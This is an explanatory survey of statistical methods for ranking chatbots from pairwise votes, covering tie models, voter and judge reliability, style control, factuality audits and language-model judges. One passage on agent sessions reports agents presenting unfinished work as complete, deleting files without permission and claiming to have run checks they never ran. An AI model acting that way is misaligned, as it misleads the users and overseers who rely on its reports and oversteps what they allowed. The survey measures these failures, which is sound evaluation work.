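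A smaller model, Davidson's with one fitted number per chatbot, may be the best compromise. It has 258 parameters and cut the held-out error on all results from 54.3 to 37.8. It also had the best held-out score of any tie model on a measure that weights all pairs equally. The 10-parameter Rao–Kupper model did no better on that measure than the single-parameter one.

The rankings hardly changed between models. Any two of the 30 statistical models in the study, including Bradley–Terry with ties counted as half wins and with ties dropped, gave rankings with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.96. With 129 chatbots, that means at most about 165 of the 8,256 pairs switched order, and most of the movement was in the lower ranks. A tie model therefore adds little for a site that only wants an ordered list. It is more useful for predicting how often users will notice a difference, but the site then has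 to publish tie parameters that mean little by themselves. The fixed cosine values even depend on the order in which the chatbots are listed.

### Models whose performances move together

Two versions of the same chatbot may do well on the same prompts and badly on the same prompts. If one is slightly better, it may then win more reliably than an unrelated chatbot with the same advantage. To allow for this, Ameli and colleagues treat each chatbot's performance as an average level $\mu_i$ plus a random part, and let the random parts be correlated. In the version without ties, the chance of winning becomes

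$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mu_i - \mu_j)/\sqrt{s_{ij}}}} \qquad s_{ij} = \sigma_{ii} + \sigma_{jj} - 2\sigma_{ij}$$

where $\sigma_{ii}$ is the variance of chatbot *i*'s performance and $\sigma_{ij}$ is its covariance with that of *j*. A difference in level of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when $s_{ij}$ is 1, but 73% when the two performances move together closely enough to reduce it to 0.25.

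A full set of covariances for 129 chatbots would have 8,385 entries, so the covariance model uses a simplified structure. Adding this to Bradley–Terry, with ties counted as half wins, raised the number of parameters from 129 to 645. The error on the fitted data fell from 29.7 to 17.4, but on held-out data it fell only from 27.4 to 27.1, and the measure that weights all pairs equally got slightly worse. Covariance changed the rankings more than the tie parameters did, but these results give little reason to prefer the new rankings.

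The covariances are also hard to interpret, because the votes determine only $s_{ij}$, the variance of the difference between two chatbots, and many sets of covariances produce the same $s_{ij}$. Ameli and colleagues used the fitted model to group chatbots into tiers, with ChatGPT-4o and an experimental Gemini 1.5 Pro alone at the top. The distances they clustered were the differences in level divided by $\sqrt{s_{ij}}$. These distances already reflect the ranking, so the close match between tiers and ranking, which they find notable, is unsurprising.

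### Voters who are more or less reliable

A careless voter and a careful one have equal weight in an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, give each voter *k* an ability $\theta_k$ that multiplies the difference between the two log-strengths:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j \mid \text{voter } k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta_k (s_i - s_j)}}$$

When the log-strengths differ by 1, a voter with an ability of 2 picks the stronger model 88% of the time, and a voter with an ability of 0.2 picks it 55% of the time. An ability of zero means random voting, and a negative ability means the voter tends to pick the weaker model. Despite its name, the method fits all the votes together, as Bradley–Terry does, and each vote influences the strengths in proportion to the voter's ability.

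The votes alone can't fix the scale, because doubling every model's strength and halving every voter's ability leaves all the probabilities the same. Reversing the sign of both also leaves the probabilities the same, but it turns the ranking upside down. When Liu and colleagues left the scale free, two of five runs from random starting points gave one order and three gave its reverse. They solved the problem by making the abilities add up to 1, which assumes that most voters vote sensibly.

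They tested am-ELO on early Chatbot Arena data, with 33,000 conversations from about 13,000 internet addresses. They had to discard all but the 42 voters who had cast at least 50 votes, which left 4,321 votes on 20 models, or 13% of the total. am-ELO predicted votes with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.750 for the same fit without voter abilities. Each figure has a reported uncertainty of about 0.007, so the improvement is modest at best.

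The method did better at finding voters whom the researchers had deliberately corrupted. Its F1 was about 0.90, or up to 0.95 with a stricter cut-off, and it reduced the resulting disagreement in the rankings to 30% of its level under the other methods. But the corruption was easier to detect than ordinary carelessness. Even the "random" voters never kept a true win, because half of their wins became ties and the other half losses. A person who clicks at random will agree with the ranking about half the time, and separating that person from a mediocre voter takes many more votes.

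A voter's estimated ability also measures how closely they agree with the ranking, and so with the other voters. An expert who notices errors that most people miss could receive a low estimate.

### Judges with different sensitivities and tastes

These methods are better suited to panels of language-model judges than to the public, because each judge can deliver thousands of verdicts. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) use the same formula as am-ELO but require every judge's sensitivity to be positive. They fix the scale by setting the average log-strength and log-sensitivity to zero, and prove that the solution is unique as long as the competitors aren't all equally strong.

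An older model, Crowd-BT, instead gives each voter a fixed chance of reporting the opposite of the right verdict. A voter who flips 10% of verdicts gets even the most lopsided duels wrong that often. Xu and colleagues think low sensitivity, which causes errors mostly on close duels, describes language-model judges better. *Who can we trust?* (2026) adds a similar parameter for each judge, and can also use the probability that a judge attaches to its verdict.

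In simulations by Xu and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals from the judge-aware model contained the true strength about 95% of the time. Intervals from plain Bradley–Terry contained it less often, and adding duels made this worse because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. However, the simulated judges saw every pair equally often and all favoured the better model to some degree. Under those conditions, a better model still wins more of the pooled duels, so with enough duels plain Bradley–Terry would rank the models correctly but get the size of the gaps between them wrong.

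On real data, the researchers used six weaker judges and two stronger ones, whose estimated sensitivities ranged from 0.046 to 3.5. Accounting for these differences raised the Spearman correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. However, the reference ranking came from the judge-aware model fitted to all the data, which favours that method.

Comparing the rankings with human votes is a more independent test. Ten language models judged conversations from Chatbot Arena, and the resulting ranking of 20 chatbots had a correlation of 0.996 with the human ranking when the sensitivities were included and 0.970 when they were not. Including them moved GPT-4 from third place to first, but its lead over Claude-v1 was only 0.003, and each estimate had a margin of error of about 0.2. Xu and colleagues also report that the confidence intervals became 5% narrower on average, but the range of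 fitted scores shrank by about a third, so the intervals were wider relative to the gaps between chatbots.

A model that gives each judge a single sensitivity can't represent judges who want different things. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two pieces of code. A is correct but terse, and B is polished but contains a fatal bug. A coding expert prefers A 62% of the time, while two general judges each prefer it 15% of the time. The pooled figure is 31%, so Bradley–Terry ranks B higher, and collecting more verdicts makes that ranking look more certain. Changing the judges' sensitivities doesn't help, because a positive sensitivity can't reverse a preference.

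Their model therefore adds a second set of scores for each judge's departures from the consensus. These departures must average zero across judges and be uncorrelated with the consensus scores, so that the two sets can be separated. In the example, the consensus still puts B first, but the output also shows that the expert disagrees. Someone has to decide whose opinion should count, because that can't be inferred from the votes. Yu and colleagues report better predictions of held-out verdicts on four real datasets, especially when judges disagreed in ways that mattered.

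The main version of this model needs enough votes from each judge to link all the competitors, and few visitors to a public site would cast that many. All of these methods also need a record of who cast each vote. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined four collections of judgments and found that two had discarded the annotators' identities.

### A leaderboard for each prompt

Even a perfectly reliable voter may prefer one model for mathematics and another for fiction. Ranking models separately in each category would account for this, but narrow categories get too few votes. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate that a stable ranking for questions about the database language SQL needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Only 0.6% of Arena's prompts are about SQL, so collecting that many would take at least 500,000 votes overall. Another option is a mixture model, which assumes that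 duels fall into a few hidden groups, each with its own set of model strengths, though Fang and colleagues describe such models as "notoriously difficult to analyze".

Prompt-to-Leaderboard (P2L) keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but uses a language model to compute every strength from the prompt *z*. Frick and colleagues took small models with up to 7 billion parameters and replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a strength for each of 130 chatbots. They trained these models on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to make those votes as likely as possible. P2L takes only the prompt as input, so it can rank the chatbots before any of them has replied.

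On 41,507 held-out votes, P2L predicted preferences better than the ordinary leaderboard, by a margin several times the leaderboard's own gain over a coin flip. This is strong evidence that a single strength score per chatbot leaves out a lot of what determines a vote.

The researchers also used P2L as a router, which sends each prompt to the chatbot with the highest predicted strength. They entered four versions on Chatbot Arena in January 2025 and collected 8,616 votes. The best version scored 1,389 points, against 1,364 for Gemini-exp-1206, the strongest chatbot available to it. The router would therefore be expected to win about 54% of duels between them. When each was scored in its own weakest category, the router led by 51 points. It sent many mathematics prompts to OpenAI's o1 and many creative ones to Gemini. The best version had 1.5 billion parameters and outscored the larger ones,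 probably by chance.

Since P2L learned from Arena votes, its success on Arena could partly reflect those voters' tastes. A test on LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with known answers, partly addresses this concern. The 7-billion-parameter router scored 59.3, higher than any single chatbot in its pool.

A company can also use P2L to get a single ranking for its own mix of work. P2L predicts the win probability for each pair of chatbots on each of the company's prompts, averages the predictions across prompts, and fits an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to the averages. For Chinese and mathematics, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to come close to the ranking from actual votes in the category. The company needs no votes of its own, but the method depends on the 1.5 million votes used to train it, and its predictions are likely to be weaker for kinds of work that rarely appear on Arena.

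Frick and colleagues also extended the method to "both are bad" votes, which most rankings discard or treat as ties. They add an imaginary bad model with a strength of 1, so that the chance of a "both are bad" vote is

$$P(\text{both bad} \mid z) = \frac{1}{1 + p_A(z) + p_B(z)}$$

If two chatbots have strengths of 2 and 1 on a prompt, voters should reject both answers 25% of the time. If the strengths are 20 and 10, voters should reject both only 3% of the time, although the ratio is the same. The strengths therefore provide some information about absolute quality, which ordinary duels don't. However, the zero point depends on what voters consider bad, and Chen and colleagues found that Arena's voters became harder to please.

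P2L is much harder to check than an ordinary leaderboard. Anyone can recompute Bradley–Terry strengths from a table of wins, but P2L predicts the strengths for each prompt with a neural network, and most prompts have at most one real vote. P2L also can't estimate a newly released chatbot's strength until someone collects votes on it and retrains the network.

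## Do voters reward better answers or better presentation?

Voters reward both, and a vote doesn't show which one decided it. Someone who picks the left-hand answer on Arena may have checked its facts or just liked its headings. *From Lists to Emojis* reports a strong bias towards lists, links, bold text and emojis, and language models can rank higher on preference leaderboards by exploiting it.

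By August 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high on Chatbot Arena, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users thought they deserved. The site's researchers responded with style control, which estimates how much presentation affects votes and removes that effect from the scores.

### Length and format as covariates

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, kept the Bradley–Terry model and added covariates, which are measured features of each duel. In terms of log-odds, the model becomes

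$$\ln \frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = s_i - s_j + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k$$

Here $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the log-strengths, $z_k$ measures how much more of feature *k* appears in *i*'s answer than in *j*'s, and $\gamma_k$ is that feature's effect on the vote. The first version had four features: the length of the answer in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages.

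For each feature, the researchers divided the difference between the two answers by their sum. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. They then rescaled each feature by its standard deviation to make the coefficients comparable. Finally, they fitted the same logistic regression as before, with one extra column per feature, estimating the model strengths and the coefficients together.

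The regression can separate length from strength because the same two models meet on many prompts, and the difference in length between their answers varies from prompt to prompt. If A beats B more often when A's answer is longer, length gets a positive coefficient. If every model always wrote answers of one fixed length, the votes would contain almost no information to separate the two effects.

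Length mattered far more than formatting. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version of the model, in which the coefficient was 0.2381 for length and 0.0290 for headings. If two models are equally strong, the one whose answer is one standard deviation longer should therefore win about 56% of the time, an advantage of 41 Elo points. The same difference in headings gives an advantage of 5 points.

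The advantage from length is modest in one duel, but a model that always writes long answers gets it every time. Suppose A's answers are always one standard deviation longer than B's, and A wins 55% of their duels. The log-odds of 55% are 0.20, less than the 0.24 that length alone would produce. After the correction for length, A ranks just below B, with an expected win rate of 49% at equal length.

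When Li and colleagues first applied the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied ChatGPT-4o for first place, and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third.

The later version also included emojis and tone, with tone graded from very negative to very positive. With these additions, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. Other leaderboards use other covariates. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) adds loading time to length and formatting, since a user may prefer an answer partly because it arrived sooner.

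By August 2025 style control was the default for ordinary chat on Arena. A leaderboard for search, where models look things up on the web before answering, opened on 6 August. Arena returned it to the plain Bradley–Terry model on 26 August because it had noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently and wanted to study the difference first. This caution was sensible, since a style coefficient estimated from one kind of duel may not apply to another. Extra length may be padding in casual chat but evidence the user asked for in a search answer.

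### Length-controlled AlpacaEval and Polyrating

Li and colleagues took the idea from AlpacaEval, an automatic test that uses a language model to judge a model's answers against those of a fixed baseline model. Early versions strongly favoured long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois and colleagues (2024) fitted a logistic regression with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero to predict the win rate for answers of equal length.

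Unlike Arena, AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model and passes the difference in length through a curve that flattens out, so a huge difference counts for little more than a large one.

To check how easily a developer could exploit length, Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be brief or detailed. Its win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the length correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The correction also raised the test's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's ranking had no length correction at the time, so the improvement suggests that the automatic judge had favoured length even more than human voters did.

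*Polyrating*, by Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), generalises the method. It adds adjustments for particular tasks to a model's base rating, and further terms capture biases such as a preference for longer answers. Because so many terms could fit noise, each adjustment has a prior distribution that pulls it towards zero unless the votes clearly support it. Votes on older tasks can then help estimate ratings for a new one. For a small leaderboard, this may be more useful than the bias terms, because a few hundred votes in a new category are rarely enough for a separate ranking.

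### Which side, and whose chat

Covariates can also describe the circumstances of a duel. When Arena began inserting duels into ordinary one-model chats in 2026, it found that the new votes were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same developer as the model that had written the earlier turns of the conversation.

In May 2026 Arena added a covariate for each. Leaving out the style terms, the log-odds that the left-hand model wins are in effect

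$$s_L - s_R + \alpha\, d + \delta\,(o_L - o_R)$$

where *d* is 1 for an inserted duel and 0 otherwise, and *o* is 1 for a model that shares a developer with the earlier turns. The fit estimates α and δ from the votes, so the strengths no longer have to account for either advantage. Arena applied the correction to its text, vision, search and document leaderboards, but its changelog doesn't give the size of either effect.

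The left-hand bias is probably the less harmful one. If each model appears on the left half the time, the advantage nearly cancels out. For example, if α is 0.2 and A would beat B 62.2% of the time without the bias, A would win 66.8% of duels from the left and 57.4% from the right, for an average of 62.1%.

The same-developer bias doesn't cancel out, because some developers' models write the earlier turns in many more chats than others do. Suppose δ is also 0.2, and X's models wrote the earlier turns in 40% of the chats and Y's in 10%. X's models would then have an average advantage of 0.06 over Y's in these duels, or about 10 Elo points. That is more than the 7-point gap at the top of Arena's text list, although the inserted duels are only part of the total.

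The cause of the bias is less clear. A model may continue more smoothly from text written by a closely related model, or people who chose a developer's model for a chat may already like its style. Those people's preferences are real but don't represent everyone else's well.

### When style is part of the answer

One objection to style control, which Li and colleagues raise themselves, is that length and formatting can make an answer better. A worked solution to a mathematics problem is longer than a bare result, but it is easier to check and perhaps more likely to be right. If longer answers are more often correct, the regression will give length a positive coefficient even if no voter cares about length, and a model that usually shows its reasoning will lose points for doing so.

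The correction can also be too weak. A confident tone may win votes, and if the regression has no covariate for tone, the effect stays in the models' estimated strengths. Adding covariates reduces this problem but increases the risk of overcorrection, since each one could remove something that users rightly value. When a model answers a frightened patient, for example, cheerfulness might be a fault but kindness is surely a merit, and a covariate for tone could remove the effect of both.

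One argument for the correction is that almost any model can write twice as much if its developer trains it to, and users can ask for a shorter or longer answer in the prompt. A ranking that rewards length therefore gives developers a reason to add padding, and it partly reflects differences that users could change themselves. The controlled score estimates only which model voters would choose if the two answers looked alike. Arena lets visitors see the ranking with and without the correction, and LMArena included the code for it in its open-source package.

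Ordinary votes can't show how much of the length effect reflects real merit. Li and colleagues call their analysis observational and propose randomised trials. An experimenter could, for example, show voters the same solution with and without headings, or with and without a paragraph of filler. Until there are such trials for each kind of task, style control works best as a check on a ranking. A model that keeps its place after style control probably didn't get there through presentation, while a large drop is a reason to read the model's answers.

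In 2026 Arena added a different approach, looking directly for mistakes that a polished answer might hide. It argued that rewarding style isn't wrong in itself, because good formatting and prose are important in a chat.

### Do voters notice mistakes?

Early evidence was fairly reassuring. Chiang and colleagues asked experts to rejudge a sample of Chatbot Arena duels without knowing the models' names, and to check the facts. Visitors' votes matched the experts' verdicts 72–83% of the time. Two experts agreed with each other about 79% of the time on one pairing of models and 90% on the other. The researchers attributed most of the remaining gap to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. However, one pairing was GPT-4 Turbo against Llama 2 13B, a much weaker model whose errors would have been easier to spot than those of today's best systems.

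Arena's factuality ranking, which launched in July 2026, uses a much larger audit. The system picks duels at random and breaks each answer into separate claims. It keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web, such as a claim about the current US president's age but not one about whether he is doing a good job. Search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena calibrates these probabilities against a set of carefully verified claims.

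| | Text | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Duels audited | about 130,000 | about 40,000 |
| Claims checked | over 1.3 million | over 700,000 |
| Duels with at least one checkable claim | 76% | 88% |
| Claims per answer | 5 | nearly 10 |
| Share of claims that were true | 87% | 89% |

These figures imply about two false claims for every three text answers and about one per search answer, so voters had plenty of errors to catch.

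Models' factuality scores had only a weak positive correlation with their preference scores. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as Arena gave factuality more weight. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or held steady, Claude and Gemini models fell or held steady, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 dropped sharply. Nearly every developer's preference scores had climbed over time, but only OpenAI's factuality scores had also improved steadily. Google's most factual models were still those in the Gemini 2.5 series, which is several generations old.

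A high place on a preference leaderboard is weak evidence that a model gets its facts right, even if voters notice errors. A voter might notice a wrong date in a long, useful answer and still prefer that answer to a short one that is correct but unhelpful. To find out what voters notice, one would have to compare answers of similar length and usefulness and see how often the more accurate one won.

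The factuality measure is also biased. It averages over claims, so an answer with one true claim beats one with nine true claims and one false claim. A model that makes no checkable claims ties with an opponent whose claims are true overall and beats one whose claims are false overall. Arena never penalises a lack of checkable claims in this part of the score, and relies on the votes to do so.

The published ranking therefore combines the two signals. It fits one set of strengths by minimising

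$$(1 - w)\,L_{\text{votes}} + w\,L_{\text{facts}}$$

plus a small penalty that discourages extreme values. Each *L* is the Bradley–Terry error on one kind of result, and *w* is 25%. For facts, the result of a duel isn't a plain win or loss but a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how much more truthful one answer was.

Suppose A and B are the only two models, A gets 60% of the votes, and its average factual result is 0.4. The combined fit gives A a win probability of 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 55%, which reduces its lead from 70 Elo points to 35.

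The 25% weight is a judgment call. Arena says in *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) that this weight is enough to keep unfactual models from scoring high while still respecting human preference. It also acknowledges that the fact-checking is more pedantic than most people would be. The weight seems a fair compromise for casual questions, but someone drafting a legal document might want a higher one, especially since legal and government tasks had the least accurate claims of any field. The factuality ranking was optional at launch, so visitors who didn't open the filters saw the ordinary ranking.

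### Expert questions and expert voters

Better-informed voters might catch more errors. Arena Expert, which opened in November 2025, selects expert prompts but does not check who is voting, so it does not test this. It keeps the 5.5% of prompts that show the most specific and demanding reasoning, while an older category, Arena Hard, keeps about a third. Arena reports that the expert prompts separate the models more sharply.

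People who write such prompts probably know more about the subject than the average visitor, and they have a reason to read the answers closely. But a student can paste in an exam question without being able to judge the solution. Strong and weak models differ most on difficult work, so a sharper separation between them could come from the questions themselves and isn't evidence that the voters are more accurate.

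MedArena and SciArena restrict who votes. On MedArena, where the voters are clinicians, Wu and colleagues found that only about a third of the questions resembled the factual recall questions on a medical exam. Most were about tasks such as choosing a treatment, writing notes or talking to patients. When the clinicians explained their votes, they mentioned depth and detail, or clarity of presentation, more often than accuracy.

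The best explanation may be that both answers were usually accurate enough, so the clinicians voted on presentation, though experts could also be as easily impressed by it as everyone else. A clinician who needs to explain a diagnosis to a patient has good reason to care about clarity. The MedArena ranking also stayed stable after Wu and colleagues controlled for length and formatting, so style alone doesn't explain which models the clinicians preferred.

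Zhao and colleagues used a weighted kappa to measure how consistently researchers voted on SciArena. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. The kappa was 0.76 between different researchers judging the same duels, and 0.91 when researchers judged the same duels again later. Votes from such a panel are much less noisy than random clicking. The researchers could still share a blind spot, because a high kappa only shows that they agree.

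None of these sites had experts and the general public vote on the same large set of duels, so differences between their rankings could come as easily from the questions, models or dates as from expertise. The small check on early Chatbot Arena votes is the more direct comparison, and it suggests that experts mostly agree with the public but catch some errors that the public misses.

### Preferences and right answers

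Votes contain information about correctness. Frick and colleagues' router, which followed voters' predicted preferences, outscored every chatbot in its pool on LiveBench, whose questions have known answers. That result would be very hard to explain if votes reflected only presentation.

The weak correlation in Arena's factuality audit doesn't contradict this. LiveBench includes mathematics and programming, where a voter can often run the code or see that a result makes no sense. Many of the claims in the audit were incidental facts in ordinary conversations, which few people would look up. The router also chose a chatbot separately for each prompt, while the audit compared overall scores, and a model can be excellent at mathematics but often get dates wrong.

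A preference rank is a better guide to correctness when voters can see mistakes. When errors appear only later, as with a contract clause or a summary of a long report, an evaluator needs a test with verified answers or an audit by someone with time to check.

### Scoring what happens in real sessions

Agents make checking even harder. An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task, for example by running commands, searching the web and editing files. According to Arena, sessions in one week of 2026 averaged about 16.5 tool calls. About 32% of recent sessions had at least 128,000 tokens of input in the final turn, roughly the length of a novel. Few people would read two such sessions side by side before voting.

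For Agent Arena, the site therefore replaced the duel with a randomised experiment. Each session gets a model at random, and Arena records what happens. The first version used five signals:

- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether the user's praise outnumbered complaints
- whether the agent fixed a mistake after a correction
- how quickly it recovered from a failed command
- whether it tried to use a tool that doesn't exist

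For each signal, a model's score is its average outcome minus the average over all models:

$$\text{effect}(m) = E[Y \mid m] - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m'} E[Y \mid m']$$

Here *Y* is the outcome of a session and *M* is the number of models. If three models succeed in 70%, 60% and 50% of their sessions, their effects are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. The overall score is the average across signals. Because users don't choose the model, difficult tasks don't go disproportionately to the models with the best reputation. On 13 August 2026, Arena (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 first among the models on its chart of performance against cost, at +12.19%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at +10.86%.

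Random assignment keeps a comparison fair only if the comparison includes all the sessions, and two of the original signals left some out. The score for corrections counted only cases where a user had corrected the agent. Suppose one model makes ten mistakes and fixes eight, while another makes two and fixes one. The first would score 80% and the second 50%, although the second left fewer mistakes unfixed and needed far less supervision. Similarly, the score for failed commands gave no credit to a model whose commands never failed. Arena changed both scores in the autumn of 2026 so that avoiding errors now counts.

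Several of the signals still depend on what users notice. Arena found that agents sometimes present unfinished work as complete, and a user who believes the agent may well press the approve button. The Alignment Index checks session records for this behaviour, as well as for unauthorised actions and false attribution. The first edition covered 27 models and 90,000 sessions, and Arena (2026) reports that newer generations did better. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, but even leading models still deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks they never ran.

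Agent rankings can look very different from the ranking by chat votes. On 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the main text list but came seventh, with 1,291 points, in Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which combines task completion, users' praise and complaints, response to corrections and reliability with commands. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 1,487 points, 107 more than the next model. The two lists cover different work and use different evidence, so the gap doesn't measure how far voters are misled. A buyer might still choose Gemini, because its median coding task cost $2.17 and took 17 minutes, while Fable's cost $33.11 and took about an hour.

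## Can a language model judge the duels?

A language model judging the duels can reproduce most of a human ranking, even though it disagrees with people on roughly a fifth to a third of them. It is also far cheaper than a crowd. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) report in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* that ranking one model with their automatic test, Arena-Hard, costs $20. But a machine judge has its own biases, and collecting more verdicts doesn't remove them.

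### From a judge prompt to a ranking

The evaluator sends the judge a question, two answers labelled A and B, and some instructions. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) told their judges to check each answer against the formatting rules in the question, ignore length and order, and finish with A, B or, for a tie, C. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) used a shorter prompt and asked the judge only to pick the answer it was more confident was correct.

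Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so evaluators usually run each duel twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which ranks image-editing models, requires the judge to choose a winner each time. It records a win only if the judge picks the same image in both orders. Otherwise, it records a tie.

Arena-Hard takes its 500 prompts from 200,000 that visitors typed into Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 Turbo rated each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge. The researchers kept prompts with at least six of the seven and drew two from each of 250 topics. The judge first writes its own solution, then compares the two answers on a five-level scale from strong preference for one to strong preference for the other. Heavy defeats count for more than narrow ones, which keeps some of the information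 that a plain win or loss discards.

Arena-Hard compares each model with only one opponent, an early version of GPT-4. Judging each pair of answers in both orders takes 1,000 verdicts per model, or 19,000 for a list of 20 that includes the GPT-4 baseline. Comparing all 190 pairs of models would take 190,000. A Bradley–Terry fit adds little here, because every model has faced the same opponent and the ranking is the order of win rates against it.

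A fixed baseline goes out of date, though. A leaderboard copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Arena-Hard-Auto* shows that OpenAI's o1-mini scored 92% against the baseline by November 2024. At that level, the margin of error on a model's Elo-scale rating is nearly twice as wide as at 50%, because so few duels have uncertain outcomes. The method also assumes that two models' results against the baseline predict how they would do against each other, which fails if preferences are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena* lists 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing ones in version 2.0, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges.

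Sampling is a compromise between one baseline and all pairs. On their two largest sets of questions, Remeli and Hardt judged a random 20–30% of the possible duels, and the rankings matched accuracy about as well as on smaller sets where they ran every duel.

### Agreement on single duels

In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a judge's preference matched the majority of human raters on 81.3% of 400 pairs of replies by simulated caregivers. Pairs of experts who rejudged early Chatbot Arena duels agreed with each other about as often, 79–90% of the time. The image judge in GenArena matched human choices less often, on 68.0% of pairs.

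Judges also disagree with one another. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared 19 of them, and on a single reading two judges picked the same winner 77% of the time on average. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports 78%, but with a kappa of only 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the caregiver replies. Two judges often agree by chance when one side wins most of the duels, so the 78% is probably weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Agreement was lowest in duels between two closely related Qwen models.

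### Agreement on the final ranking

A mediocre judge can still produce a good ranking if its mistakes don't favour particular models. Suppose people prefer A to B in 60% of duels, and the judge reverses the human choice at random 32% of the time. It then picks A in 0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.32 = 53.6% of duels. Over 1,948 duels, one for each prompt in GenArena's basic track, A would almost always come out ahead, although its lead would shrink from 70 Elo points to 25. If the judge instead favours B's writing style enough to put B ahead, more duels make the wrong order look more certain.

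GenArena's results fit this account. Despite the 68% on single pairs, its ranking for basic editing had a Spearman's rho of 0.87 with Arena's human ranking of the same 11 models. The correlation fell to 0.50 for edits that combine several reference images. Li, Qu and colleagues attribute this to Arena's simpler prompts. That explanation is plausible, but hard to distinguish from the possibility that the judge is weaker on complicated images.

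Li, Chiang and colleagues checked Arena-Hard against Chatbot Arena's English ranking of 20 models in April 2024, alongside two older automatic tests:

| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Pairs of models with non-overlapping confidence intervals | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Confident agreement with Chatbot Arena | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |

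A tau of 0.80 means that the two rankings put 19 of the 190 pairs in opposite orders. The rho values are nearly equal, but MT-Bench could separate fewer than a quarter of the pairs, so much of its order was uncertain.

The last row is an average over pairs of models, where a pair scores 1 if both rankings confidently put the models in the same order, −1 if they confidently put them in opposite orders, and 0 if either ranking is unsure. If the average covered all pairs, it could not exceed the share of pairs that Arena-Hard separates, but the average is 90.9% and the share is 87.4%. The published average probably covers only the pairs that Chatbot Arena had separated.

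Arena-Hard's headline figure of 98.6% comes from a different comparison, in which the researchers first corrected both rankings for length and formatting. Tau then rose to 0.94, which leaves about six pairs in opposite order. Without the correction, rho varied widely with the choice of judge, from 0.95 with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 with Llama 3 70B.

Duel rankings can also be checked against accuracy instead of human votes. Remeli and Hardt used five benchmarks with known answers, removed any multiple-choice options, and had judges compare the models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. With gpt-oss-20b, a small open OpenAI model, as judge, rho between the duel ranking and the accuracy ranking was above 0.9 on four of the five benchmarks. The exception was SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, only 4.9% of which the judge could answer.

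### Position, length and family

Position bias can be large in single verdicts. In 500 pairs of answers to reasoning questions, OpenAI's o3 picked the answer labelled A 65% of the time. If the labels were assigned at random, an unbiased judge would have picked A about 50% of the time. Tripathi and colleagues left GPT judges out of their study partly because of a "pronounced positional bias".

Position bias can still have little effect on a ranking. When Li, Chiang and colleagues ran Arena-Hard in one order only, with the baseline's answer always first, confident agreement was 84.2% instead of 90.9%, but rho was 0.95, no lower than with both orders. A constant bonus for the first answer moves every model's win rate in the same direction, so the ranking barely changes. Using one order also halves the number of verdicts, which would lower confidence even without position bias. Swapping the answers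 matters more when models are compared directly with each other and some happen to appear first more often.

To measure the effect of length, the same researchers told Llama 3.1 70B to explain things in as much detail as possible. Its answers grew from 606 to 834 tokens on average, and its win rate against the baseline rose from 44.5% to 53.5%, a gain of about 63 Elo points. But Gemini 1.5 Flash also wrote longer answers when told to be chatty, and its score fell from 78.6% to 68.2%, so length alone did not determine the score.

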